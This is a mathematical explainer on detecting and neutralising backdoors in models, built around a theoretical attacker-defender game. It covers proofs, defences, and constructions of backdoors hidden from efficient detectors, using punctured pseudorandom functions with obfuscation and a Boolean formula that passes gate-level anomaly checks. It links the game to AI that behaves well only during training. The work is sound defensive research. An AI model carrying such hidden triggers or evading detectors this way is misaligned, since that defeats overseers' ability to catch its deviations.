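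If the attacker learns $x^*$ before choosing f, it can set $f=1_{x^*}$ and $f^*=1_b$ for a random string b. (In the rare event that b equals $x^*$, the attacker picks a different f.) These functions differ only on $x^*$ and b, so they meet both conditions as long as ε is at least $2/2^n$. The defender receives either $1_{x^*}$ with a random input or $1_b$ with $x^*$. In both cases it sees the indicator function of a random string and an unrelated random string, so the two cases have exactly the same distribution. No defender can win more than half the time, even though the attacker has used no cryptography.

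In this attack, the original function answers 1 on $x^*$ and the attacker removes that answer. The order of moves in the real game prevents this, because the attacker has to commit to some $f=1_a$ before the trigger is drawn, and the trigger almost never equals $a$. The original function therefore almost always answers 0 on $x^*$, so the backdoored function has to answer 1 there, and $1_{x^*}$ is the only function in the class that does. A defender who rejects whenever the answer is 1 then loses with probability only $2^{-n}$.

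The same example shows that a backdoor can be detectable at runtime even when inspecting the model cannot reveal it. If the attacker picks $a$ at random, then $1_a$ and $1_{x^*}$ are both random indicator functions, so someone who sees the function without an input cannot tell whether the attacker has changed it, even with unlimited computing power. A runtime defender, who also sees the input, can almost always tell.

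### How the VC dimension limits the defender

Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues covers every class of functions and a defender with unlimited computing power. If d is the VC dimension, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof shows that the defender's probability of losing can be brought below 15dε, and that an attacker can always keep it at ½(d − 1)ε or more, up to the one half that guessing gives. The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), nothing beats guessing.

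The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives all but one of them probability ε each under D and puts the remaining probability on the last one, s. The original function is 0 on s and takes random values on the other d − 1 inputs.

If the randomly drawn trigger is s, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker flips the answer on $x^*$ and leaves the other answers unchanged. This changes exactly a fraction ε of the answers under D, and the class contains the altered function because it contains every labelling of the set.

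A random list of labels is still random after someone flips one of them, so when the input is anything other than s, the defender sees the same distribution with or without the backdoor and can only guess. Such inputs occur with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses on half of them. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender loses about 0.05% of games this way.

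### Learning the function again

To win, the defender needs to predict the original function's answer on the given input and compare it with the given function's answer. The defender does not have the original, but the given function agrees with it almost everywhere. The defender can therefore use the given function to label random inputs, and learn the original again from these examples, nearly all of which are labelled correctly.

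The proof uses a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 random examples labelled by a function in the class, it predicts the label of one new random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) notes that this error bound is optimal up to a constant factor.

*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) describes the graph that the method uses. Each point is a way that some function in the class labels all m inputs, including the new one, and a line joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. The m − 1 known labels leave at most two possible labellings. If there are two, they differ only on the new input, so a line joins them. The method gives every line a direction in advance and predicts the labelling that the line points to.

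The predictor errs only if the line points away from the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that one can always choose the directions so that at most d lines point away from each labelling. Each of these lines corresponds to one of the m inputs, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the m, so the probability of error is at most d/m. For indicator functions, every line points to the labelling with only 0s, so a predictor that has seen only 0s will predict another 0.

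If the number of examples m is too small, the predictor is inaccurate, but if m is too large, the sample is likely to include inputs on which $f^*$ differs from f, and these can mislead the predictor. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), so that each sample contains such an input with probability at most one fifth. The defender repeats the prediction r times with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the majority disagrees with the given function.

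There are two ways to lose:

- If the defender received the original function, the vote goes wrong only if more than half the predictions are wrong. On average at most a fraction d/m of them are, so this happens with probability at most 2d/m.
- If the defender received the backdoored function, at least a quarter of the votes must come from misleading samples, or at least a quarter from errors that the predictor would have made with correct labels. The probability of the first is at most $e^{-r/200}$, and of the second at most 4d/m.

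The two cases are equally likely, so with enough votes the overall probability of losing is about 3d/m. More votes don't reduce this further, because they all concern the same input, and the predictor may be bad at that input whatever sample it is given.

With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples. The defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most 2% of the time, so the average error is at most 1.5%. With 2,000 votes, misleading samples add less than 0.01%. The attacker can always force an average error of 0.05%, and the theorem leaves open the constant factor of 30 between that and 1.5%.

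Voting helps because a single prediction can't avoid the compromise. The best sample size for one prediction would be about 45,000 examples, and the bound on the probability of losing would be 4.5%. Voting's relative advantage grows as ε shrinks, because it reduces the probability of losing from order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ to order $d\varepsilon$.

Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from work on data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts training examples instead of the model. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) divides the training set into blocks, trains a model on each block and combines their predictions by vote. An attacker who can replace a fraction η of the examples can spoil only about one block in seven. The best achievable error is of order dη, the same form as in the game.

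The defence depends on the trigger being random. The predictor's error is small on average over D, and it is also small on average at the trigger, because the trigger is drawn at random from D after the attacker has fixed f. In the indicator example, where the attacker knows the trigger before choosing f, the predictor would be given only 0s and would predict 0 at $x^*$, the one input where the original function outputs 1.

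### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues give a second defence that keeps the suspect function and looks at its neighbours. The distance |h − f| between two functions is the fraction of inputs, under D, on which they disagree. The defender starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over the class, and reweights it so that functions far from the given function $f'$ become exponentially less likely:

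$$Q_{f'}(h)\;\propto\;P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}.$$

The defender draws one function h from this Boltzmann distribution and accepts if h gives the same answer as $f'$ on the given input. m now sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around $f'$.

If two functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, their distances to any third function differ by at most ε. The weights therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$, and so does the total that normalises them, which gives

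$$Q_{f^*}(h)\le e^{2m\varepsilon}\,Q_f(h)\quad\text{for every }h.$$

The attacker chose $f^*$ after seeing the trigger, but this inequality limits how much that choice can matter. If a function drawn from the neighbourhood of f gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ with some small probability, one drawn from the neighbourhood of $f^*$ does so with at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$ times that probability. The neighbourhood of f doesn't depend on the trigger, and the trigger is random, so the defender loses with probability at most

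$$e^{2m\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_f}\,|h-f|.$$

Increasing m makes the neighbours of f more accurate but gives the attacker more influence. With m of order 1/ε, the bound is of order dε log(1/dε), which is worse than voting by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues show that no better bound can follow from this inequality. In the example, m = 500,000 gives a bound of about 4%.

They nevertheless consider this defence more promising for real models. It needs only one draw, while voting requires learning the function many times. A defender might also approximate the neighbourhood by making small random changes to the model's weights, without training anything from scratch. The theorem does not cover this shortcut, because random changes to the weights need not produce functions in the right proportions. They also hope the defence could reveal odd behaviour already in the original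 function, which counts as correct in the game.

### What the worst-case choice of function costs

The attacker chooses the original function $f$, so the theorem has to hold even for the function in the class that is hardest to defend. Honest training usually produces a more predictable function. Christiano and colleagues therefore also analyse a game in which $f$ is drawn at random from a known distribution, which the defender uses as the prior. The attacker can still choose any $f^*$ in the class.

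The average distance between f and its neighbours is then at most

$$\frac1m\times\text{(entropy of the labels that }f\text{ gives to }m\text{ random inputs)}.$$

Entropy measures how hard the labels are to predict. The VC dimension limits this entropy, because a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways, where e ≈ 2.718. With d = 1,000 and m = 500,000, the natural logarithm of this bound is about 7,200, which leads to the 4% above.

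The entropy can be far lower if the honest function comes from a narrower distribution. For example, if training produces one of $2^{100}$ functions with equal probability, the entropy is at most 69, and the probability that the defender loses falls to about 0.04%. A defender who can't rule out any function in the class therefore has a guarantee about 100 times weaker than one who knows how training produces the honest function.

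The 4% bound doesn't require f to come from the prior. If the defender chooses the prior that makes the labels of m random inputs as hard to predict as possible, the same bound holds for every f in the class. To cover the worst case, the defender gives up only the benefit of a more informative prior.

The attacker in the theorem's proof draws f at random from $2^{d-1}$ labellings, so the limit doesn't depend on one peculiar function, and knowing the distribution wouldn't help the defender. An average-case assumption helps only if the honest functions have some pattern that the defender can exploit.

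Relying on such a pattern is risky, since a prior that excludes the true f may lead the defender to reject honest answers. The defender can check for this by measuring how far the neighbours of the given function are from it. The same inequality, applied in the other direction, gives

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_f}|h-f|\le e^{2m\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_{f'}}|h-f'|+\varepsilon\right).$$

In the example, the defender loses with probability below 0.1% if the neighbours disagree with the given function on one input in 10,000 on average. This holds whichever function the defender received, so the defender can check whether the prior suits a particular model without seeing the original.

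### What the defender needs

In the game, the defender gets the full description of the function, one input, the function's output on that input, the values of ε and δ, and as many random examples from D as the defender wants. These are demanding requirements, but voting needs less. It uses the function only to label examples, so a client with black-box access could run it too.

The assumption that the defender has the model's full description is realistic for a client who receives the weights. The defender must also act last, as Christiano and colleagues assume, because a trainer who can push updates later could tamper with the detector.

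A client could use the inputs it receives in ordinary operation as examples of harmless inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) likewise assumes that harmless inputs come from interaction logs. Examples of triggers are harder to get, since they come from deliberate testing or are found after an incident, but the defender in the game never needs one.

However, the guarantee holds only if the logged applications include none from Snoogle's customers. If those customers submitted one application in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 logged applications would contain two of theirs on average, and about 86% of samples would contain at least one. The bank should therefore use applications from before it deployed the model.

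The number of examples is a bigger obstacle. In the example, 2,000 votes with separate samples require 400 million applications. Larger models need more examples. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the theorem guarantees a 1% failure rate only if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 1.5 billion. Each vote then needs about 300 million examples.

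Such figures probably overstate the difficulty, because bounds based on the VC dimension are known to be loose for neural networks. ARC argues that the defence will work better than the bounds predict wherever learning does, because the defence consists of learning.

The defender also has to know a class that contains both functions. This is plausible if the client specified the architecture, but less so if the trainer chose it. A result on data poisoning hints at how much the error could grow if the class does not contain both. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unavoidable extra error rises from order dη to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. If dη is 0.001, the extra error rises from about 0.1% to about 3%, ignoring constants. The paper's method draws a function with a probability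 that falls exponentially with its error, much like the averaging defence. Nobody has proved a corresponding result for the game.

The bank would also have difficulty knowing ε, because it never had the original classifier and can't measure how often its own classifier disagrees with it. Accuracy tests give only a rough bound on ε, since a test on 10,000 applications would not reveal a disagreement rate of one in a million.

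The least realistic premise is that the trigger is random. This fits an attacker who wants a particular input misjudged but did not help choose it, such as an accomplice's existing loan application. It doesn't fit Snoogle's original business, in which customers alter their applications to create triggers. A predictor trained on ordinary applications might still refuse an altered one, in which case the defence would succeed, but a small average error doesn't guarantee accuracy on deliberately constructed inputs.

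The Alignment Research Center suggests studying other restrictions that would break the symmetry between the two functions. The attacker might be free to choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing power. The center studied the game because of an analogy with AI systems that behave well only during training, where nobody draws a trigger at random either.

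Finally, neither defence has a limit on its running time. The graph in the voting defence can have astronomically many points, and finding suitable directions for its lines takes exponential time. A defender with a realistic amount of computing power needs a faster way to learn the function, or a method that doesn't involve learning.

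## Which classes of model can be defended in polynomial time?

Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can win their game against every attacker who changes few enough answers. More precisely, there must be a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε with

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{p(n,1/\delta)},$$

some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the number of input bits. Every function in the class must have a description of polynomial length, as a network with polynomially many weights does.

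The bound on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, almost no class would be defensible, because an attacker can force an error of about dε/2, where d is the VC dimension, even on a defender with unlimited computing power. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, no defender wins more than about 50.05% of games.

A defender with unlimited computing time wins for every class whose functions have descriptions of R bits, where R is a polynomial. Such a class contains at most $2^R$ functions. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes $2^d$ functions, so the VC dimension d is at most R. The voting defence loses with probability below 15dε, which is less than δ once ε is below δ/(15R). So when a class is not efficiently defendable, the defender has enough information to win but not enough computing time.

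### Learning as a fast defence

The voting defence relearns the original function from examples that the suspect function has labelled. Corollary 5.2 replaces the slow part of this defence, the prediction method, with an efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner. Such a learner takes random examples labelled by any function in the class and, with high probability, finds a close approximation to that function in polynomial time. Any class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable.

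The proof sets the learner's error rate and its probability of failure to δ/12 each, so a learned function gives the wrong answer on a random input with probability at most δ/6. The defender learns r functions from separate samples and takes a vote among them as before. By the same reasoning, a false alarm has probability at most δ/3 and a missed trigger at most $2\delta/3+e^{-r/200}$. With r just above 200 ln(1/δ), the average of these two probabilities is below δ. For δ = 1%, the defender learns 922 functions, each with an error rate of about one input in 1,200.

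The learner needs m examples, where m is polynomial in n and 1/δ. The polynomial p must then make ε so small that a sample of this size contains a changed answer with probability at most one fifth. The published proof instead sets m just above 1/(5ε), as with the unlimited defender. That would require exponentially many examples if ε were $2^{-n}$, but fixing m at the number the learner needs avoids this.

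Linear classifiers, for example, are efficiently defendable, because linear programming finds one that fits any consistent set of examples.

The game draws the original and backdoored functions from the same class, but the voting argument uses that class only to learn the original. The backdoored function could be anything, including a heavily obfuscated circuit, as long as the original belongs to a learnable class that the defender knows. If the bank knows that an honest loan classifier would have been linear, Snoogle can't hide a randomly drawn trigger by delivering a more complicated model.

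### Defending a class that nobody can learn

Theorem 5.3 shows that a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. It uses the random oracle model, in which every program can look up entries in a shared, infinite table of random bits. For each n-bit key K, the class contains a function $f_K$ whose value on x is the table's entry for K followed by x.

To predict $f_K$ on new inputs, a learner would have to find K, which it can only do by trying the $2^n$ possible keys one at a time. No polynomial-time learner can therefore succeed.

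The defence is to accept everything. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who has chosen $f_K$ has no other function close enough to serve as a backdoored version. A non-uniform distribution doesn't help the attacker, who can only change answers on inputs of probability at most ε. For small enough ε, the class has too few nearly identical functions to cover a useful share of such inputs.

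The defender wins in this example only because the attacker has no legal move, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class so that each description also lists one exceptional input and the answer to give there. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor by listing the trigger as the exception. The defender reads the description and rejects if the given input is the exception. (If D is not uniform, the defender also has to check by sampling that the exception is not a common input.) Defence is therefore possible even though learning the function remains infeasible.

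They still call the example somewhat contrived. It needs the random oracle, because a program that contained the table would be exponentially large. The description also reveals where the exception is, which no real attacker would do.

To remove the oracle, one could replace the table with a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but an efficient algorithm that sees only its outputs can't tell it from a random function. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why they can't be learned efficiently. An efficient learner would find a good approximation from examples of the pseudorandom function but not from examples of a random one, so checking the approximation on a few fresh examples would distinguish the two.

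Christiano and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 5.4) that if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Substituting a pseudorandom function doesn't prove this, because pseudorandom functions are only guaranteed to be secure when the key is random. Here the attacker picks both keys, and some pseudorandom functions have pairs of keys that give almost identical functions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that closing this gap may not be too difficult.

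### Puncturing a key

The defence above relies on a description that reveals the change. Theorem 5.5 shows that an attacker can hide the change if the class contains every polynomial-size circuit. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which lets the owner of a key K make a punctured key for any input x\*. The punctured key gives the correct value on every other input, but the value on x\* still looks random to someone who holds only the punctured key.

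The oldest construction of pseudorandom functions, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, has this property. It uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches one random seed into two. The seeds form a binary tree with the key K at the top, where each seed produces the two below it. An input of n bits determines a path down the tree from K, going left for every 0 and right for every 1. The function's output is one bit of the seed at the end of the path.

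The key punctured at x\* consists of the n seeds that lie just off the path for x\*, one at each level. The path for any other input leaves this path at some level and continues from one of those seeds, so the holder can compute that input's value. The seeds on the path for x\* are missing, and if the generator is secure, nobody can recover any part of them from the punctured key. With n = 128 and 128-bit seeds, the punctured key takes up 2,048 bytes.

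Boneh, Lewi and Wu point out that a punctured key of this kind reveals the punctured input. The positions of the listed seeds in the tree determine x\*. An attacker who put a punctured key into a model without disguising it would therefore reveal the trigger to the defender.

### Hiding a trigger in a circuit

Theorem 5.5 assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker sets D to the uniform distribution over the $2^n$ inputs, draws a random key K, and uses an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function $C_K$ as the original function. The trigger x\* is then drawn at random. The attacker punctures K at x\* and builds a circuit that outputs a hard-coded wrong answer on x\* and uses the punctured key on every other input.

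The proof compares this circuit with the original by way of a third one that the attacker never uses. With $K_{x^*}$ for the punctured key, the three are:

$$f=iO\big(x\mapsto C_K(x)\big),$$

$$\tilde f=iO\left(x\mapsto\begin{cases}C_{K_{x^*}}(x)&\text{if }x\ne x^*\\ C_K(x^*)&\text{if }x=x^*\end{cases}\right),$$

$$f^*=iO\left(x\mapsto\begin{cases}C_{K_{x^*}}(x)&\text{if }x\ne x^*\\ 1-C_K(x^*)&\text{if }x=x^*\end{cases}\right).$$

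The value on the last line of each of the two punctured circuits is a single stored bit, which the attacker computed with K before discarding K. The attacker also pads the circuits to the same size before obfuscating them, as iO requires.

The backdoored function $f^*$ differs from $f$ on exactly one input, so $ε$ is $2^{-n}$. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input $x$, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The proof shows that these two cases look alike by moving from one to the other in three steps, a technique called a hybrid argument.

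1. Replace (f, x) by (f, x\*). The attacker chose f before chance drew x\*, so x\* is as random relative to f as x is. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution, and this step needs no hardness assumption. It relies on the rule that the attacker can't choose the trigger.
2. Replace (f, x\*) by ($\tilde f$, x\*). The circuits inside the two obfuscations give the same answer on every input, because $\tilde f$ stores the correct bit for x\*. The guarantee of iO therefore applies, and it holds even for a detector that knows x\*.
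3. Replace ($\tilde f$, x\*) by ($f^*$, x\*). These differ only in the stored bit. Here the proof uses the security of puncturing, and through it the existence of one-way functions.

For the last step, suppose that a detector could tell $\tilde f$ from $f^*$ with advantage a. Someone who holds the punctured key, the input x\* and a bit b could then test whether b is the true value $C_K(x^*)$ or a random bit by building the circuit with b stored in it, obfuscating it and running the detector on the result. The obfuscated circuit is $\tilde f$ if b is the true value, and is equally likely to be $\tilde f$ or $f^*$ if b is random. The test therefore has advantage a/2, which must be negligible if the puncturing is secure. The obfuscator has to run in polynomial time, because otherwise the test would be too slow to contradict the security of the puncturing.

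Adding up the steps gives, for every polynomial-time detector A,

$$\big|\Pr[A\text{ accepts }(f,x)]-\Pr[A\text{ accepts }(f^*,x^*)]\big|\le \alpha_{iO}+2\alpha_{punc},$$

where the two terms on the right are the largest advantages that efficient algorithms can have against the obfuscation and the puncturing. The defender wins with probability at most one half plus half of this sum. The game also offers random labelled examples, but these add nothing, because the defender can draw uniform inputs and run the circuit on them.

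An ε of $2^{-n}$ is below every polynomial bound, so no choice of p in the definition makes the class defendable. The construction works for every x\*, so the attacker doesn't need a lucky trigger. The only secret here is the right answer on one input, so the attacker also doesn't need the lock that hid backdoors in obfuscated networks.

### Which premises the attack needs

A defender with unlimited computing time can beat this attack by trying all $2^n$ keys, finding the one whose function matches the given circuit on a few thousand random inputs, and comparing that function's answer with the circuit's on the given input. The general voting bound also shows that such a defender can win. If n is 128 and the circuits have descriptions of a billion bits, the VC dimension is at most a billion, and the defender loses with probability below about $4\cdot10^{-29}$.

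*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a similar gap in a game where the attacker chooses the inputs. Every task of bounded VC dimension has a defence, but for some tasks an attack built with cryptographic tools rules out any defence.

The defender's time limit matters less if another party, even an untrusted one, can do the hard computing. The forum post *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* analyses a version of the game in which an untrusted AI with unlimited computing power supplies the suspect function f and then must answer the defender's questions. The defender can also query the original function g before deployment. The trigger is a uniformly random input, and g can be any function with a polynomial-size description.

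The defender first collects the values of g on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all functions in the class that match g on these inputs. With high probability, every function in B disagrees with g on fewer than one input in n, so on nearly every input at least 99% of B agrees with g. The AI has to state the size of B and prove that this size is correct, using a known kind of interactive proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check.

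For each input x, the AI has to prove that more than 99% of B agrees with f on x. If x is a trigger and f is wrong on it, at most 1% of B agrees with f, so the claim is false and the proof fails except with small probability. The defender flags x whenever the proof fails.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.5, whose defender works alone. Against the obfuscation attack, the defender wouldn't need access to the original, since the backdoored circuit agrees with it on n³ random inputs except with probability $n^3/2^n$. The defender can therefore check an answer in polynomial time, and the obstacle is finding one. The post acknowledges that its AI has to perform extremely hard computations and stay available after deployment, so the result is far from a practical defence.

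A defender who knows the original key K can win easily by computing $C_K(x)$ for the given input and rejecting if the circuit's output differs. The Alignment Research Center concludes that defenders may do better by looking at how a model was made than by examining only the finished model. In this construction, a client could demand K and the random numbers used for obfuscation, rebuild f and compare it with the circuit it received. An honest trainer could comply, but doing so would disclose everything the obfuscation was meant to protect.

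The attack also needs an original function that nobody can learn. The one in the proof gives answers that look random, so a bank would have no use for it as a classifier. The theorem shows that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, but an efficient defence may still work for the functions that clients want. Ordinary training is some evidence that a model's behaviour is learnable. It isn't conclusive, because the defence has to predict the honest model's answers, including its mistakes, and a retrained model makes different mistakes.

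iO may be a stronger assumption than the result requires. Its job in the proof is to conceal the punctured point, and cryptographers had already built "private" puncturable functions from LWE, whose punctured keys conceal it without any obfuscation. An attacker could use a key punctured at a random input y as the original function and the same key punctured at x\* as the backdoored one.

Such a key still returns a bit at its punctured point, but the bit is wrong about half the time. The defender can't tell which point the attacker punctured, and so can't tell whether the bit there is right. When it is right, the backdoor fails and the defender wins by the rules of the game. The defender would therefore win up to about three quarters of games, compared with one half in Theorem 5.5. That is still too few, because an efficiently defendable class must allow any confidence short of certainty.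 Christiano and colleagues don't prove this version.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

By Theorem 6.1, the defender needs no examples when the model is a decision tree of polynomial size and D is uniform. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, starting at its root and going left or right according to the bit, until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Its size s is its number of leaves.

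The defender runs the tree once on the given input and counts the different bits that it checked on the way to the leaf. This number is the depth of the leaf. Under the uniform distribution, an input reaches a particular leaf of depth k with probability $2^{-k}$. The defender rejects if

$$2^{-\text{depth}}\le\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

A random input causes a false alarm with probability at most δ, because the tree has at most s leaves and the input reaches each leaf that leads to rejection with probability at most δ/s.

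To see why the defender catches the trigger, consider the original tree f and the backdoored tree $f^*$, which give different answers on x\*. Let their leaves for x\* have depths k and k\*. Every input that agrees with x\* on the bits checked by either tree reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs as well. They make up a fraction of at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. The attacker may change at most a fraction ε, which gives

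$$2^{-k}\cdot2^{-k^*}\le\varepsilon.$$

Because x\* is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f, $2^{-k}$ is greater than δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, if ε is below δ²/s², then $2^{-k^*}$ must be below δ/s, and the defender rejects. An attacker who wants to change very few answers has to make the tree check many bits before it gives the wrong answer, and the defender can detect this by counting those bits.

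For a tree with 1,024 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input that reaches a depth of 17 or more, which happens to fewer than 0.8% of random inputs. The guarantee holds if the attacker changes fewer than about one answer in 10 billion. In that case, a trigger that reached a leaf of depth 16 or less in the original tree reaches one of depth at least 18 in the backdoored tree.

Learning would also defend this class, though more slowly. Apparently no one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size decision trees from random examples under the uniform distribution. Efficient algorithms exist if the learner can choose its own inputs, which the defender can do because it has the tree. These algorithms generally evaluate the tree at least once per input bit, whereas the depth check evaluates it once in total.

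This proof relies on the uniform distribution. Suppose that the first 20 bits of every real application were equal to one another. A path that checked all 20 and found only 1s would then be as common as a path that checked just one and found a 1, and the depth check would reject every application on the longer path. The proof also works for other distributions with independent bits, after adjusting the probabilities, but the entries on a loan application are not independent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even under non-uniform distributions.

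### When every step looks ordinary

A mechanistic defence exploits the way the suspect function computes its answer. The depth check is mechanistic because it uses only the computation on the given input. A defender could try the same idea on Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. For each gate, the defender would work out how often each combination of incoming values occurs on random inputs, and flag an input that produces a rare combination.

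Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original function is $x_n$ AND $x_{n-1}$. The attacker wants to change the answer only on the input whose first n − 1 bits are 1 and whose last bit is 0. An obvious way is to add a part that outputs 1 when the first n − 1 bits are 1. On a random input that part outputs 1 with probability only $2^{-(n-1)}$, so the check would catch it.

Read's formula computes the same function in stages. Write a product for AND and ∨ for OR, start with $g_1=x_1$, and continue with

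$$g_k=(g_{k-1}\vee x_nx_k)\,x_k\qquad\text{for }k=2,\dots,n-1.$$

The output is the last value, $g_{n-1}$. If $x_n$ is 1, each stage simplifies to $g_k=x_k$, so the output is $x_{n-1}$, as in the original function. If $x_n$ is 0, each stage simplifies to $g_k=g_{k-1}x_k$, so the stages multiply all the other bits together, and the output is 1 only on the trigger.

On random inputs, $x_n$ is 1 half the time, and when it is, any given stage often has the value 1. On the trigger, every stage also has the value 1, but for a different reason, which can't be found by inspecting any single gate. On a random input, each combination of incoming values occurs at each gate in the formula with probability at least 1/8, while the trigger occurs with probability $2^{-n}$.

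The defender could catch this backdoor by checking pairs of values that don't meet at one gate, since $g_{k-1}=1$ and $x_n=0$ occur together on only one random input in $2^k$. But an attacker could then spread the rare event over three values, and it is unclear how many values the defender would have to check together. Christiano and colleagues suggest first rewriting the formula in a simpler form, since the obvious version of the same function fails the check. A general method would have to work however the attacker disguised the formula, and for arbitrary circuits Theorem 5.5 implies that no efficient method succeeds if iO and one-way functions exist.

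Empirical work has had more success on trained networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) judges an input by how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's answer to it. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much an answer depends on particular training examples. On language models, the method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so guessing would score 0.5.

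The paper attributes the success to directions in weight space along which small changes don't affect normal behaviour but have an unusually large effect on answers to triggers. The averaging defence relies on a similar condition: functions near the suspect one agree with it on ordinary inputs and disagree on the trigger.

The method also worked against attacks that disguise triggers in the network's internal representations, which defeated several other detectors. These results don't conflict with Theorem 5.5, because such attacks are far weaker than cryptographic obfuscation. The results concern backdoors that attackers have planted in trained networks, whereas the theorem only requires that one undetectable attack exist.

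### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Neither kind of proof works for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, a class between decision trees and arbitrary circuits. A circuit has logarithmic depth if the longest chain of gates from input to output grows only as fast as log n. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Christiano and colleagues ask whether this class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions.

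The defender can't rely on learning circuits of logarithmic depth. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm learns them if it is hard to compute discrete cube roots, which means recovering a number from its cube modulo the product of two large unknown primes. This problem is closely related to the security of RSA encryption. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) gives separate evidence. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, it constructs pseudorandom functions that these circuits can compute, and a class that contains a pseudorandom function can't be learned efficiently.

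The attacker can't simply reuse the proof of Theorem 5.5 either. The tree construction of pseudorandom functions applies its generator n times in a row, so its depth is already more than logarithmic. The functions of Banerjee and colleagues avoid that problem, but the attacker must also puncture the key and hide the punctured point. The resulting circuit must still be shallow, which obfuscation does not guarantee.

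A positive answer would give a natural example of a class that is defendable but not learnable, which the random-oracle construction did not provide. A negative answer would mean that a random trigger can be hidden from every efficient detector even in formulas, which have a much simpler structure than general circuits. Neither this question nor Conjecture 5.4 appears to have a published answer as of October 2026.

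## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

The undetectability theorems show that no efficient algorithm can tell certain backdoored models from honest ones. A client doesn't need to tell them apart if some procedure makes either kind safe to use. Such a procedure can change the input, replace the model's answer, alter the weights, or control how the trainer produces the model.

The signature backdoor is the simplest to neutralise. It works only if the last n bits of an input contain a valid signature, so a client can block it by replacing those bits with random ones before running the model. Random bits almost never form a valid signature, because otherwise anyone could forge one by guessing. The client loses only the information in the replaced bits, which is very little if they are the last digits of a loan amount.

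This remedy requires the client to know where the signature would be. Snoogle could put it in any of the input's coordinates, and a client who overwrote all of them would destroy the input. For images, the client could randomise the lowest-order bit of every pixel value, but Snoogle could anticipate this and use the next bit up.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a more general remedy in 2022, known as smoothing. The client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the model on many noisy copies and averages the outputs:

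$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I_d)}\big[\tilde h(x+t)\big].$$

The model's outputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and d is the number of input values. Theorem 7.1 gives two guarantees:

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

$$\mathrm{err}(\bar h)\le\mathrm{err}(\tilde h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where err is the average absolute difference from the true labels.

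The bound on how fast the output can change holds for every model, even one built maliciously. Noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution, so any function has almost the same average over both. The published proof drops a cross term when it compares the two distributions. The standard formula for the overlap of two Gaussians fixes this and improves the constant from $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$ to about 0.8.

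The accuracy bound assumes that the true label changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a region of finite volume. Noise moves an input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which changes its true label by at most about $L\sigma\sqrt d$. The factor of 2 in the bound allows for noise that moves an input outside the region.

The number of noisy copies doesn't depend on d. About 1,060 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

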